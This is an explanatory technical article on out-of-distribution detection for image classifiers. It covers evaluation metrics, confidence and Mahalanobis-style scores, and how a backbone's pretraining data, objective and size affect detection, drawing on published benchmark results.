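# How out-of-distribution detection depends on model size, pretraining data and pretraining objective

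## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how is it measured?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of detecting when an input is unlike the data a machine-learning model can handle. It matters most for classifiers, because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its classes. For example, a phone app that identifies 200 species of garden birds from photographs will name one of those species even when given a picture of a bus, possibly with a high probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average. The task's name comes from their paper, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

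Photographs of the 200 listed species are in-distribution (ID) for the app, and photographs of anything else are OOD. An escaped parakeet is near-OOD because it closely resembles the ID birds. The bus, a patch of carpet and a screen of static are far-OOD. Whether a photograph is ID depends on its label, so a blurred photograph of a listed robin is still ID.

A detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The response to an alarm depends on the application. The bird app can show no name. For self-driving cars and medical screening, *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) suggests using a cautious fallback policy or handing over to a person. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) adds the option of switching to a safe state.

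Most detectors now compute their scores from a large vision model that someone else pretrained for another purpose. The choice of model can matter more than the choice of score, so the effects of the model's size, pretraining data and pretraining objective are worth studying in their own right.

### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is one of two numbers that summarise how well a score separates ID from OOD inputs. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input, so guessing gives 50%. Suppose 20 ID photographs receive OOD scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and four OOD photographs receive 12.5, 18.5, 25 and 30. The photograph at 12.5 scores higher than 12 of the ID photographs, the one at 18.5 scores higher than 18, and the other two score higher than all 20. The OOD photograph therefore has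 the higher score in 70 of the 80 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 87.5%.

FPR95 is the percentage of OOD inputs a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. In the example, the detector must accept 19 of the 20 ID inputs, so it accepts everything scoring 19 or less. That includes two of the four OOD photographs, giving an FPR95 of 50%. Lower is better, and guessing gives 95%. A detector with a reasonably good AUROC can therefore still accept half of the OOD inputs. Setting the threshold requires only ID data, which is convenient because nobody has a sample of the OOD inputs that will appear in use.

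False positive rates are not always comparable between papers, because papers differ in which class they count as positive. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark suite that covers about 40 detection methods, counts OOD inputs as positive. The threshold must then catch 95% of OOD inputs, and the false positives are ID inputs flagged as OOD. In the example, the detector would have to catch all four OOD photographs and would also flag eight of the 20 ID ones, giving a false positive rate of 40%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

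Neither measure reflects how rare OOD inputs are. If 100 of 10,000 uploads to the bird app are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 50% catches 50 of them but also wrongly flags about 495 in-distribution photos, so only about one flag in eleven is correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned about unequal base rates, so they also reported the area under the precision-recall curve. Later papers mostly lead with AUROC and FPR95.

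### Backbones, features and logits

An image classifier has two parts. The backbone turns the image into a feature vector, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. Two families of backbone recur in this literature: the ResNet, a convolutional network, and the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 numbers per image and a ViT-B/16 (base size, patches 16 pixels wide) produces 768. A final linear layer, the head, then computes one number for each class, called a logit. With $z$ for the feature vector, the logit of class $c$ is

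$$\ell_c = w_c \cdot z + b_c,$$

where training sets the weights $w_c$ and the offset $b_c$. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}.$$

A frozen backbone is one that developers use exactly as released. They may train a new head on top of it, called a linear probe, without changing the backbone's features. Fine-tuning a backbone means training it further on the ID data, which does change its features.

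The backbone is first pretrained on a large collection of images, and the task it is trained on is its pretraining objective. In supervised pretraining, the network predicts a human-assigned label for each image. The usual collections are ImageNet-1k, with 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million images, and ImageNet-21k, with about 21,000 classes and 14 million images.

Image-text pretraining uses captions in place of labels. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP encodes images with one network and text with another, and its contrastive objective trains them to produce similar vectors for matching pairs and dissimilar vectors for mismatched ones. A user can then classify images without further training by writing the class names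 as captions and picking the caption whose vector is closest to the image's.

Self-supervised matching of views needs neither labels nor text. In DINO, introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), a student network learns to reproduce the output of a teacher network that receives a different crop of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, and two adjustments to the teacher's output stop both networks from giving the same output for every image. Images with nearby features often belong to the same class. Caron and colleagues reached 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet with a small ViT by labelling each image through a vote among its nearest neighbours in the frozen features.

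Masked modelling hides part of the image and trains the network to fill it in. The masked autoencoder (MAE) hides about three quarters of the patches and reconstructs their pixels. BEiT instead predicts an entry from a fixed vocabulary of visual codes for each hidden patch. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) credits masked autoencoders with state-of-the-art results at high efficiency. The masked modelling objective doesn't directly reward features that group images by kind.

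### Confidence scores

Confidence scores come from the logits. The oldest is maximum softmax probability, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel:

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_c\, p_c.$$

A low value counts as evidence that the input is OOD. The 91% figure for noise shows that the probability is not very informative on its own, but OOD inputs still tend to get lower values than ID inputs, and detection depends only on how inputs rank relative to each other.

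Softmax discards information, however. With three classes, the logits (9, 1, 1) and (5, −3, −3) give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on differences between logits, yet the first input has produced a much stronger response. The maximum logit keeps the difference:

$$\text{MaxLogit}(x) = \max_c\, \ell_c.$$

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using the maximum logit because the maximum probability can be misleading when there are many similar classes. An ID photograph of a dog may fit two breeds equally well. Its logits might be (9, 9, 1), so its maximum probability is only 0.5 and it looks OOD, even though its maximum logit is high. With a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, a set of scene photographs in 365 classes, switching from maximum probability to maximum logit raised average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. The gain was 2 points on ImageNet-1k and 0.14 points on CIFAR-10,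 a set of tiny images in ten well-separated classes.

The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combines all the logits:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_c e^{\ell_c / T}.$$

$T$ is a temperature, normally 1. High energy suggests an OOD input. The sum is dominated by its largest term, so energy stays close to the negative of the maximum logit. Its relation to softmax confidence is exact when $T=1$:

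$$\log \text{MSP}(x) = E(x) + \max_c\, \ell_c.$$

ID inputs tend to have a higher maximum logit and a lower energy, so the two terms on the right partly cancel, and some of the signal is lost. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two real images. A CIFAR-10 picture and a photograph of a house number, which is OOD for that classifier, had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. Over six OOD test sets, using energy cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC changed by only one point, and AUROC on the Textures set fell from 88.5% to 85.2%, so the advantage is mostly at the single threshold used for FPR95.

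*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) scores each input by the gap between its top logit and the average of the others, based on the observation that OOD inputs produce flatter logits. *TriScore* (2026) keeps the energy formula but first subtracts each class's average logit on ID data, because some classes get large logits regardless of the input.

### Distance scores

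Distance scores skip the head and work on the feature vector. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of every ID class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how widely features spread around their class means in each direction. The class-conditional Mahalanobis distance is then

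$$M_c(z) = (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c),$$

and the OOD score is the smallest of these, $\min_c M_c(z)$. A step along a direction in which ID features hardly vary counts for more than the same step along a direction in which they vary a lot. Strictly the formula gives a squared distance, though most papers drop the word. The original method also perturbed the input slightly and combined several layers of the network. Current practice, as Müller and Hein describe it, uses only the features just before the logits.

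Summing over every direction has a cost. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, took a network trained on CIFAR-100 (100 classes of tiny images) and used CIFAR-10 as near-OOD data. OOD inputs lay further out than ID inputs along the 120 directions of greatest variance. Along all the remaining directions the two groups looked alike, and those directions contributed so much to the total that they drowned the useful part. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background term:

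$$\min_c \left[ M_c(z) - M_0(z) \right].$$

Here $M_0$ is the Mahalanobis distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, regardless of label. The two terms nearly cancel in directions that do not distinguish the classes. AUROC rose from 75.0% to 81.1%.

Both versions assume that each class forms a Gaussian cloud. The features of real networks fail statistical tests of that assumption, as Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, confirmed, and their alternative does without it. They store the feature vectors of the training images, scaled to length one, and find the $k$-th closest to the scaled vector $z$ of the new input:

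$$r_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert.$$

A large $r_k$ means that the input lies in a region with few training features. The value of $k$ was 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. On a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 as ID data, the detector's average FPR95 was 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance on the same network. The detector needs more memory because it has to keep all the training features.

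### Where the two kinds of score disagree

Lee and colleagues justified their score by showing that if the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and all classes share one covariance, then the probability of each class given the features has exactly the softmax form. A single toy model can therefore supply both kinds of score.

Let the feature vector have two coordinates. Class A has mean (−2, 0), class B has mean (2, 0), both have the identity matrix as covariance (a spread of one unit in every direction), and they are equally common. The log-odds of B against A are half the difference of the squared distances:

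$$\tfrac12\left[(z_1+2)^2 + z_2^2\right] - \tfrac12\left[(z_1-2)^2 + z_2^2\right] = 4z_1.$$

The second coordinate has dropped out. It does nothing to tell A from B, so the classifier gives it no weight.

| Point | Confidence | Squared distance to nearest mean | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), the centre of B | 0.9997 | 0 | −0.8 |
| (2, 6) | 0.9997 | 36 | −0.8 |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |

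To accept 95% of ID points, the confidence threshold must be about 0.85 and the squared-distance threshold about 5.6. With these thresholds, the confidence detector accepts (2, 6), which is six units from the nearest class mean, and rejects (0, 0). The distance detector does the opposite. Maximum logit and energy also cannot distinguish (2, 6) from the centre of class B, because the two points have exactly the same logits.

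The last column is less expected, because relative Mahalanobis distance is a distance score but gives the same result as confidence on both points. Pooled over both classes, the features have variance 5 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so the background term at (2, 6) is 4/5 + 36 = 36.8. Subtracting it cancels the point's entire squared distance of 36 along the second axis. The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of irrelevant directions, so it also removes any evidence in those directions that an input is OOD.

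Both disagreements occur with real images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines ImageNet photographs to which several labels apply. Classifiers are unsure about these, much as at (0, 0), even though the images are clearly ID, and confidence scores separated them from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Conversely, classifiers' confidence on OOD images from the "striped" category of a texture collection was indistinguishable from their confidence on ID images. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that uncertainty about which label fits differs from uncertainty about whether any label fits, and that having unusual features differs from both.

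Suppose a third class C, absent from training, is also centred at (2, 0) with the same spread. It has the same distribution of features as class B, so no function of these features, including every score in this section, can separate the two. AUROC is 50% and FPR95 is 95%. Li and colleagues produced a close approximation by training a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks and then testing it on dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 53.7%. The training task did not require features that separate dogs from cats. A backbone that had learned such features elsewhere would not have this problem, which is the main reason to expect pretraining on broader data to help.

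### The ImageNet-1k test sets

Large-scale comparisons usually treat the 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes as ID, and Zhang and colleagues set a standard group of OOD datasets to use with them. Their benchmark uses 45,000 images from the ImageNet validation set as ID test data and reserves another 5,000 for tuning.

The near-OOD group consists of two sets, SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21k, so a backbone pretrained on ImageNet-21k may already have trained on them. NINCO has 5,879 images that its makers checked by hand to ensure none belongs to an ImageNet-1k class. The far-OOD group holds iNaturalist (photographs of plants), Textures (close-ups of surfaces and patterns) and OpenImage-O (a varied selection from the Open Images collection). Almost any photograph resembles one of ImageNet-1k's 1,000 diverse classes, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the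 sets by how badly existing detectors did on them and labeled the harder ones "near".

Their figures for a ResNet-50 that had trained on ImageNet-1k alone give a baseline for the six scores:

| Score | Near-OOD AUROC (%) | Far-OOD AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Maximum logit | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Energy | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 77.0 | 86.4 |
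| k-nearest-neighbour distance | 71.1 | 90.2 |

On the near-OOD sets, the three confidence scores differ by less than a point, and the 2016 baseline is as good as energy. Plain Mahalanobis distance is barely above chance on these sets, but the background correction adds more than 21 points. The nearest-neighbour score is the best on the far-OOD sets but worse than all three confidence scores on the near-OOD sets. These results are for one backbone, and the ranking changes with others.

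All of these figures are for clean ID images. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the same 1,000 classes to the ID images, the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 points. In practice, the bird app would flag more blurred photos of robins as OOD.

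## Does more pretraining data improve detection?

Backbones pretrained on larger datasets usually give better detectors, often by a wide margin. The reason is less clear, because a dataset with more images usually also has more classes and leads to longer training.

### Early results on small photographs and bacterial DNA

In early 2021, the best published AUROC with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD was about 85%. This near-OOD test is hard because some classes in the two sets are similar, such as CIFAR-10's trucks and CIFAR-100's pickup trucks. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) raised the AUROC to 96% in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They took a ViT pretrained to classify ImageNet-21k, fine-tuned all its weights on CIFAR-100, and scored test images with maximum softmax probability and Mahalanobis distance. The detector saw no CIFAR-10 images before the test.

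A ViT-B/16 reached 95.5% with Mahalanobis distance, and a hybrid with a ResNet-50 feeding the transformer reached 96.2%. Maximum softmax probability, the 2016 baseline, gave about 92% with both models, which also beat the previous record. When the two datasets were swapped, the hybrid reached 98.5%.

For comparison, one author did the task by hand, picking out images of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from a mixture of both sets. The AUROC over 3,780 images was about 96%. Because the person gave yes-or-no answers, the AUROC is just the average of the success rates on the two sets, so the error rate was about 4%. In the closest equivalent test, with CIFAR-10 as ID, a detector threshold that catches 95% of the CIFAR-100 images also flags 7% of the CIFAR-10 images, an average error of about 6%. The detector has the higher AUROC, but the two error rates are roughly the same. Some of the remaining errors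 come from faults in the data. The CIFAR-10 images that the detector scored as most like ID images included a fox labelled as a cat and a kangaroo labelled as a deer.

The improvement also depended on architecture, which made a difference of up to 14 points when Fort and colleagues fine-tuned several other networks with the same ImageNet-21k pretraining. A ResNet-50 reached only 81.7%, below the old record. A much larger ResNet reached 90.1%, although it classified CIFAR-100 slightly more accurately than the ViT-B/16 did. MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention, reached 95.3%. The experiment did not include a ViT with supervised pretraining on a smaller dataset, so its results don't isolate the effect of ImageNet-21k's size.

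Fort and colleagues tested the effect of labels by comparing a supervised ViT with a DINO backbone, which learns without labels. They stopped the ViT's fine-tuning early so that both networks had about 89% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The ViT scored 93.1% on out-of-distribution detection and the fine-tuned DINO backbone scored 88.8%, a difference they attribute to supervision. They describe the DINO backbone as pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but Caron and colleagues trained their released DINO models on ImageNet-1k, so some of the difference may come from pretraining on fewer images.

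The same paper reports a gain in genomics. The ID data were 250-letter DNA fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the OOD data came from 60 classes discovered after 2016. Fort and colleagues hid 15% of the letters in unlabelled fragments, trained a transformer to fill them in, and then fine-tuned it to recognise the ten known classes. AUROC rose from 64.8% to 77.5% with Mahalanobis distance and from 65.8% to 73.5% with maximum softmax probability.

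This is weaker evidence about data than it looks. The earlier model was a convolutional network, so the architecture changed along with the pretraining. The pretraining also used only the benchmark's own training and validation sequences, not a large outside collection. The validation sequences did include bacteria outside the ten ID classes, which may have helped. The experiment supports adding an unsupervised training stage, perhaps together with a transformer, when there are few labelled classes.

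### Forty-four ImageNet classifiers

A better test compares networks that share an architecture but differ in their pretraining data. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein evaluated 44 public ImageNet-1k classifiers with accuracies from 75.5% to 90.1%. They applied 16 scores to each model and averaged FPR95 over NINCO, SSB-hard, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The best score on average was Mahalanobis distance computed on feature vectors scaled to length one, which had a mean FPR95 of 34.9%, against 42.5% without the scaling.

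The 44 models include ten pairs where one model trained on ImageNet-1k alone and the other trained on ImageNet-21k before fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k. ConvNeXt and ConvNeXtV2 are convolutional networks. SwinV2 is a transformer that compares image patches within local windows. DeiT3 and AugReg are training recipes for the ordinary ViT. T, S, B and L stand for tiny, small, base and large. The table gives average FPR95 with normalised Mahalanobis distance.

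| Backbone | ImageNet-1k only (%) | With ImageNet-21k (%) | Same image resolution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 44.6 | 24.3 | Yes |
| ConvNeXtV2-T | 44.4 | 28.6 | No |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 37.5 | 21.0 | No |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 36.2 | 18.8 | No |
| SwinV2-B | 40.1 | 26.7 | No |
| DeiT3-S | 46.5 | 42.4 | Yes |
| DeiT3-B | 46.7 | 32.5 | Yes |
| DeiT3-L | 39.7 | 30.1 | Yes |
| AugReg ViT-S | 49.2 | 31.7 | Yes |
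| AugReg ViT-B | 48.0 | 28.3 | Yes |

The extra data helped in all ten pairs, by 15 points on average. In four of the pairs, the ConvNeXtV2 or SwinV2 model with ImageNet-21k pretraining also processes larger images than its partner, but resolution does not seem to explain much of the gain. The average improvement was 14 points in the six pairs with equal resolution and 16 points in the other four.

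The gain appears with more than one score. Across the same pairs, FPR95 with maximum softmax probability fell by 13 points on average. It fell for every pair except DeiT3-S, where it rose from 56.9% to 60.5%. FPR95 with energy fell by 30 points on average, mostly because energy does very badly on some of the models trained on ImageNet-1k alone. On ConvNeXt-B, energy accepted 90.9% of OOD images without the extra pretraining, which is close to guessing, and 40.1% with it.

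Pretraining on ImageNet-21k improved near-OOD and far-OOD detection by about the same number of percentage points. With normalised Mahalanobis distance, the average error rate over the ten pairs fell from 31% to 17% on the far-OOD sets and from 61% to 46% on the near-OOD sets. This removed about half of the far-OOD errors but only a quarter of the near-OOD errors, even though SSB-hard, a near-OOD set, takes its images from ImageNet-21k categories. On NINCO alone, the average fell from 53% to 34%.

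Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with synthetic images such as noise and solid colours, counting a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images. In six of the eight pairs with results for both models, the model trained on ImageNet-1k alone failed between 4 and 15 tests and its partner failed none. In the other two, DeiT3-B improved from 15 failures to 3, while DeiT3-S went from 10 to 11.

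### More data or just a better classifier?

Extra pretraining also makes a network more accurate on ImageNet-1k, and more accurate classifiers tend to be better detectors. The improvement in detection could therefore be a by-product of the higher accuracy.

Extra pretraining data can make up for a much smaller network. Among the AugReg models, a tiny ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k has an average FPR95 of 48.0%, the same as a base-size ViT with about 15 times as many parameters trained only on ImageNet-1k. The tiny network matches it despite being the less accurate classifier (75.5% against 79.2%), and both use the same image resolution. In ConvNeXtV2, the tiny model with the extra data (28.6%) beats the large model without it (36.2%) despite being a point less accurate, though the tiny model has the advantage of higher resolution. Extra data does not always make up for size, since DeiT3-S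 with ImageNet-21k (42.4%) is still worse than DeiT3-L without it (39.7%).

Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, found that the effect of more pretraining data depends on the detection score. They used 222 base-size ViTs from a single earlier project, which trained each from scratch for 300 epochs (passes through the dataset) on either ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k, with many combinations of augmentation and regularisation. All were then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k for 20,000 steps. This makes the comparison closer to a controlled experiment than one between public models from different teams.

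With the maximum logit, a model's FPR95 on NINCO followed its ImageNet accuracy fairly closely, whichever dataset it had trained on, so the extra data may help this score mainly by producing a better classifier. Combining ImageNet-21k pretraining with Mahalanobis distance gave the lowest error rates. The best of these detectors had an FPR95 below 30%, compared with about 45% to 60% for ImageNet-21k models using the maximum logit.

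The benefit was already present before fine-tuning. Some networks trained only on ImageNet-21k had an FPR95 of about 40% on NINCO with Mahalanobis distance. No model trained only on ImageNet-1k did that well with any score, even though those models had trained only on the ID classes. Fine-tuning then improved every ImageNet-21k network further.

The training recipe can still matter more than the data. Four of the 44 public models are standard ViT-B/16 networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Their average FPR95 ranges from 27.5% to 38.2% with normalised Mahalanobis distance and from 25.7% to 54.2% with the original version. The worst figure, 54.2%, is higher than the 49.6% of the AugReg ViT-B trained without ImageNet-21k. Choosing a backbone only by the size of its pretraining set could therefore result in a worse detector.

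### Images, classes, labels and training time

ImageNet-21k has more data than ImageNet-1k in several senses. It has about 11 times as many images and 21 times as many classes, though the average class has fewer images, about 670 instead of 1,300. Its labels also draw finer distinctions within many visual categories. The 2024 comparison used 300 epochs for both datasets, so the networks trained on ImageNet-21k also had about 11 times as many training steps.

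The number of classes in the pretraining data arguably matters most. The network that Li and colleagues trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs much the same features as cats. A million more photographs of those three classes would not change that, but adding dogs as a class would. Adding classes such as wolves and foxes might also help, since features that separate them from cats probably separate dogs from cats too. Li and colleagues therefore recommend pretraining on many classes when a detector must use a supervised model.

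Fort and colleagues suggest a different mechanism. A network trained on a small dataset can rely on shortcuts, such as recognising boats by the water around them. A larger and more varied dataset contains more exceptions, such as boats on trailers, so the network has to learn more about the objects themselves. If they are right, more images would help even without new classes.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the number of images, the number of classes, the fineness of the labels or the length of training. To separate these effects, one could train the same network on all of ImageNet-21k with its labels merged into 1,000 broad groups, or on a subset with all 21,000 classes but only 1.3 million images. Training the ImageNet-1k network for 11 times as many epochs would test the effect of training time.

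Results from one of the 44 public models suggest that extra pretraining images may help even without their labels. EVA02-S, a small ViT, learned to fill in masked parts of ImageNet-21k images and then trained on ImageNet-1k labels, without using the ImageNet-21k labels. Its average FPR95 with normalised Mahalanobis distance is 35.4%, compared with 46.5% and 49.2% for the two small ViTs in the table that trained only on ImageNet-1k, and 42.4% and 31.7% for their counterparts that used ImageNet-21k labels. Most of the benefit of ImageNet-21k might therefore be available from the images alone. However, EVA02-S works at a different resolution from either ViT, and its masked-modelling task was to predict the features of a CLIP-style model, so it also learned indirectly from web captions.

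### Do billions of captioned images help more?

The 44 models include a CLIP ViT-B/16 pretrained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-text pairs from the web. LAION-2B is more than 140 times the size of ImageNet-21k, so if the number of images mattered most, this model should detect out-of-distribution inputs much better than the four ViT-B/16 networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

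With normalised Mahalanobis distance, the CLIP model has an average FPR95 of 28.1%, compared with 27.5% and 28.3% for the two best ImageNet-21k models. The CLIP model also had some help from labels, because its developers fine-tuned it on ImageNet-12k, a labelled subset of ImageNet-21k with about 12,000 classes, before the final fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k. Among the large models, CLIP has 22.4% and the AugReg ViT 23.9%, but the CLIP model uses higher-resolution images.

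SigLIP, a variant of CLIP with a different loss function, is a cleaner case because it was trained on web captions and then directly on ImageNet-1k. It is the second most accurate of the 44 classifiers, at 89.4%, and has an average FPR95 of 24.5%. ConvNeXtV2-L with ImageNet-21k is less accurate, at 88.2%, but has a lower FPR95 of 18.8%. EVA02-L, the best detector at 17.7%, was trained on 38 million images with masked modelling and then on ImageNet-21k labels. Both of these leading detectors combined masked modelling with ImageNet-21k labels, and neither was trained directly on billions of captioned images.

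In the 2024 study by Müller and Hein, CLIP-pretrained ViTs fine-tuned directly on ImageNet-1k were in many cases at best slightly better than ViTs trained on ImageNet-1k alone. Distance scores did especially badly on them, with FPR95 commonly above 90%. The CLIP models in the 2025 results did much better, but they had the additional labelled stage, and normalising the features lowered the base-size model's FPR95 from 43.2% to 28.1%.

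These comparisons change the pretraining objective along with the data, so they do not show that web images are less useful than ImageNet images. CLIP's objective depends on the angles between vectors, and Müller and Hein suspect that the resulting arrangement of features suits existing distance scores poorly. Training on captions such as "our holiday in Kenya" also does little to teach a network to distinguish two species of antelope, whereas training on species labels requires that distinction. The results do show that using many more images does not guarantee better detection when the labels and objective also change.

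### What the scores leave unused

More data can improve a backbone's features without the detector making full use of them. Li and colleagues measured this gap by comparing the best of six ordinary scores with an oracle, a linear classifier trained on the features of both ID and OOD images and tested on new images from the same two sets. No real detector is trained on images from the OOD set used to test it. They tested twelve backbones of different sizes and pretraining methods, using ImageNet-1k as ID and a near-OOD set called ImageNet-OOD.

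Larger models with more pretraining data did better, but the oracle's errors shrank slowly. Even with the largest backbone, a DINOv2 model pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below 100%. This shortfall is a reasonable estimate of how far the features of the two sets overlap. Li and colleagues call it irreducible, meaning that no score could remove it, but that is too strong because the oracle is a linear classifier and can miss differences that a curved boundary would catch. The best ordinary score was consistently worse than the oracle. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to the feature directions most helpful for that particular OOD set closed much of the gap.

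Fort and colleagues had found something similar on CIFAR. They added the ten CIFAR-10 classes to a linear classifier on top of their fine-tuned hybrid network, with one example image per class, and used the total probability of the 100 ID classes as the score. AUROC rose from 96.2% to 98.7%, and ten images per class raised it to 99.5%. The features already contained most of the necessary information, and the classifier needed only a few examples to use it.

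Such examples are of limited use when nobody knows what the OOD inputs will be. When Li and colleagues chose the 32 feature directions that best separated ImageNet-1k from ImageNet-OOD, Mahalanobis distance became worse at detecting textures and plants.

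## Does detection keep improving as models grow?

Larger backbones usually give better detectors, but the gains tend to shrink with each step up in size, and some scores get worse. Most of the evidence comes from families of three or four public models, which is enough to show a trend but not to establish a scaling law.

### DINOv3 at three sizes

In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested the small (21 million parameters), base (86 million) and large (300 million) versions of DINOv3, the 2025 successor to DINO and DINOv2, as frozen backbones. Their simpler detector fits one Gaussian to all the ID features, ignoring class labels, and scores each input by its Mahalanobis distance from the centre. The table gives its AUROC in percent. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of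 ImageNet-1k, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CelebA contains faces.

| ID data | OOD data | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard | 71.4 | 79.5 | 86.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | NINCO | 70.0 | 80.0 | 90.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.4 | 92.3 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.7 | 99.0 | 98.3 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

The average on the two ImageNet-200 tests rises by nine points each time the number of parameters roughly quadruples, from 70.7% to 79.7% to 88.7%, with no sign of levelling off. Detection also improves with both increases in size on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the other near-OOD test.

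On SVHN the trend reverses, and the larger model does worse. The small model ranks about 3 in 1,000 pairs of ID and OOD images in the wrong order, and the large model about 17 in 1,000. The decline is small in absolute terms, but the study's second detector also does worse on the larger models, falling from 99.4% to 96.9%. On this evidence, a bird app that needed to reject only very unusual images would gain nothing from the larger backbone.

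The version of DINO matters more than size on this test. Among base-size models, AUROC on SVHN was 76.1% with the original DINO, 82.9% with DINOv2 and 99.0% with DINOv3. On CIFAR-100, however, DINOv2 scored highest at 95.2%, compared with 92.3% for DINOv3 and 89.5% for the original.

### Three students of one teacher

The three DINOv3 models are not independent. The paper that introduced them, *DINOv3* (2025), reports that the developers first trained a backbone with about 7 billion parameters, then distilled it by training each smaller model to reproduce the finished model's output. Comparing the sizes therefore shows how well students of different sizes can copy one teacher. It doesn't directly show what happens when developers train a larger model from scratch.

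Comparing distilled models of different sizes can understate the effect of size on independently trained models, at least for classification. In *DINOv2* (2023), a large ViT trained from scratch reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet-1k, two points below a giant one. The same large architecture reached 86.3% when distilled from the giant model, 0.2 points below its teacher. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for OOD detection.

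Distillation may also give the larger students shared traits that other large models lack. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) measured how often two vision models give a galaxy the same nearest neighbours, using 1,670 galaxies. On images from the James Webb telescope, overlap with the DINOv3 teacher rose from 27.8% for the small student to 37.4% for the large one, while average overlap with models outside the DINOv3 family fell from 23.0% to 18.0%. Barkley and colleagues' detection results may partly reflect properties of this teacher, which they did not test, and may not carry over to other large backbones.

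### Does the choice of detector stop mattering?

Barkley and colleagues also draw a broader conclusion, that the choice of detector matters less as backbones grow. Their second detector, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the ID features. The diffusion model estimates $s(z) = \nabla \log p(z)$, the direction in which the density $p$ of ID features rises fastest, and ReSCOPED then computes

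$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z) \rVert^2}{-\operatorname{Tr} \nabla s(z)}.$$

The numerator measures how steep the log density is at $z$, and the denominator measures how sharply it curves. An input counts as OOD if its value of $T$ is rare among ID inputs.

The two detectors are closely related. If the features follow a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, then $s(z) = -z$ and the denominator is $d$, so $T(z) = \lVert z \rVert^2 / d$, which is the Mahalanobis distance divided by a constant. The detectors would then differ only in that ReSCOPED also flags unusually small values.

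ReSCOPED and the label-free Mahalanobis distance can differ more when the features form separate clusters. In the earlier toy model, with classes centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), a single Gaussian fitted to both classes is centred at (0, 0). The label-free Mahalanobis distance is zero there, even though ID points are rarer there than near either class mean. ReSCOPED depends on the local shape of the density, so it can respond to gaps between classes.

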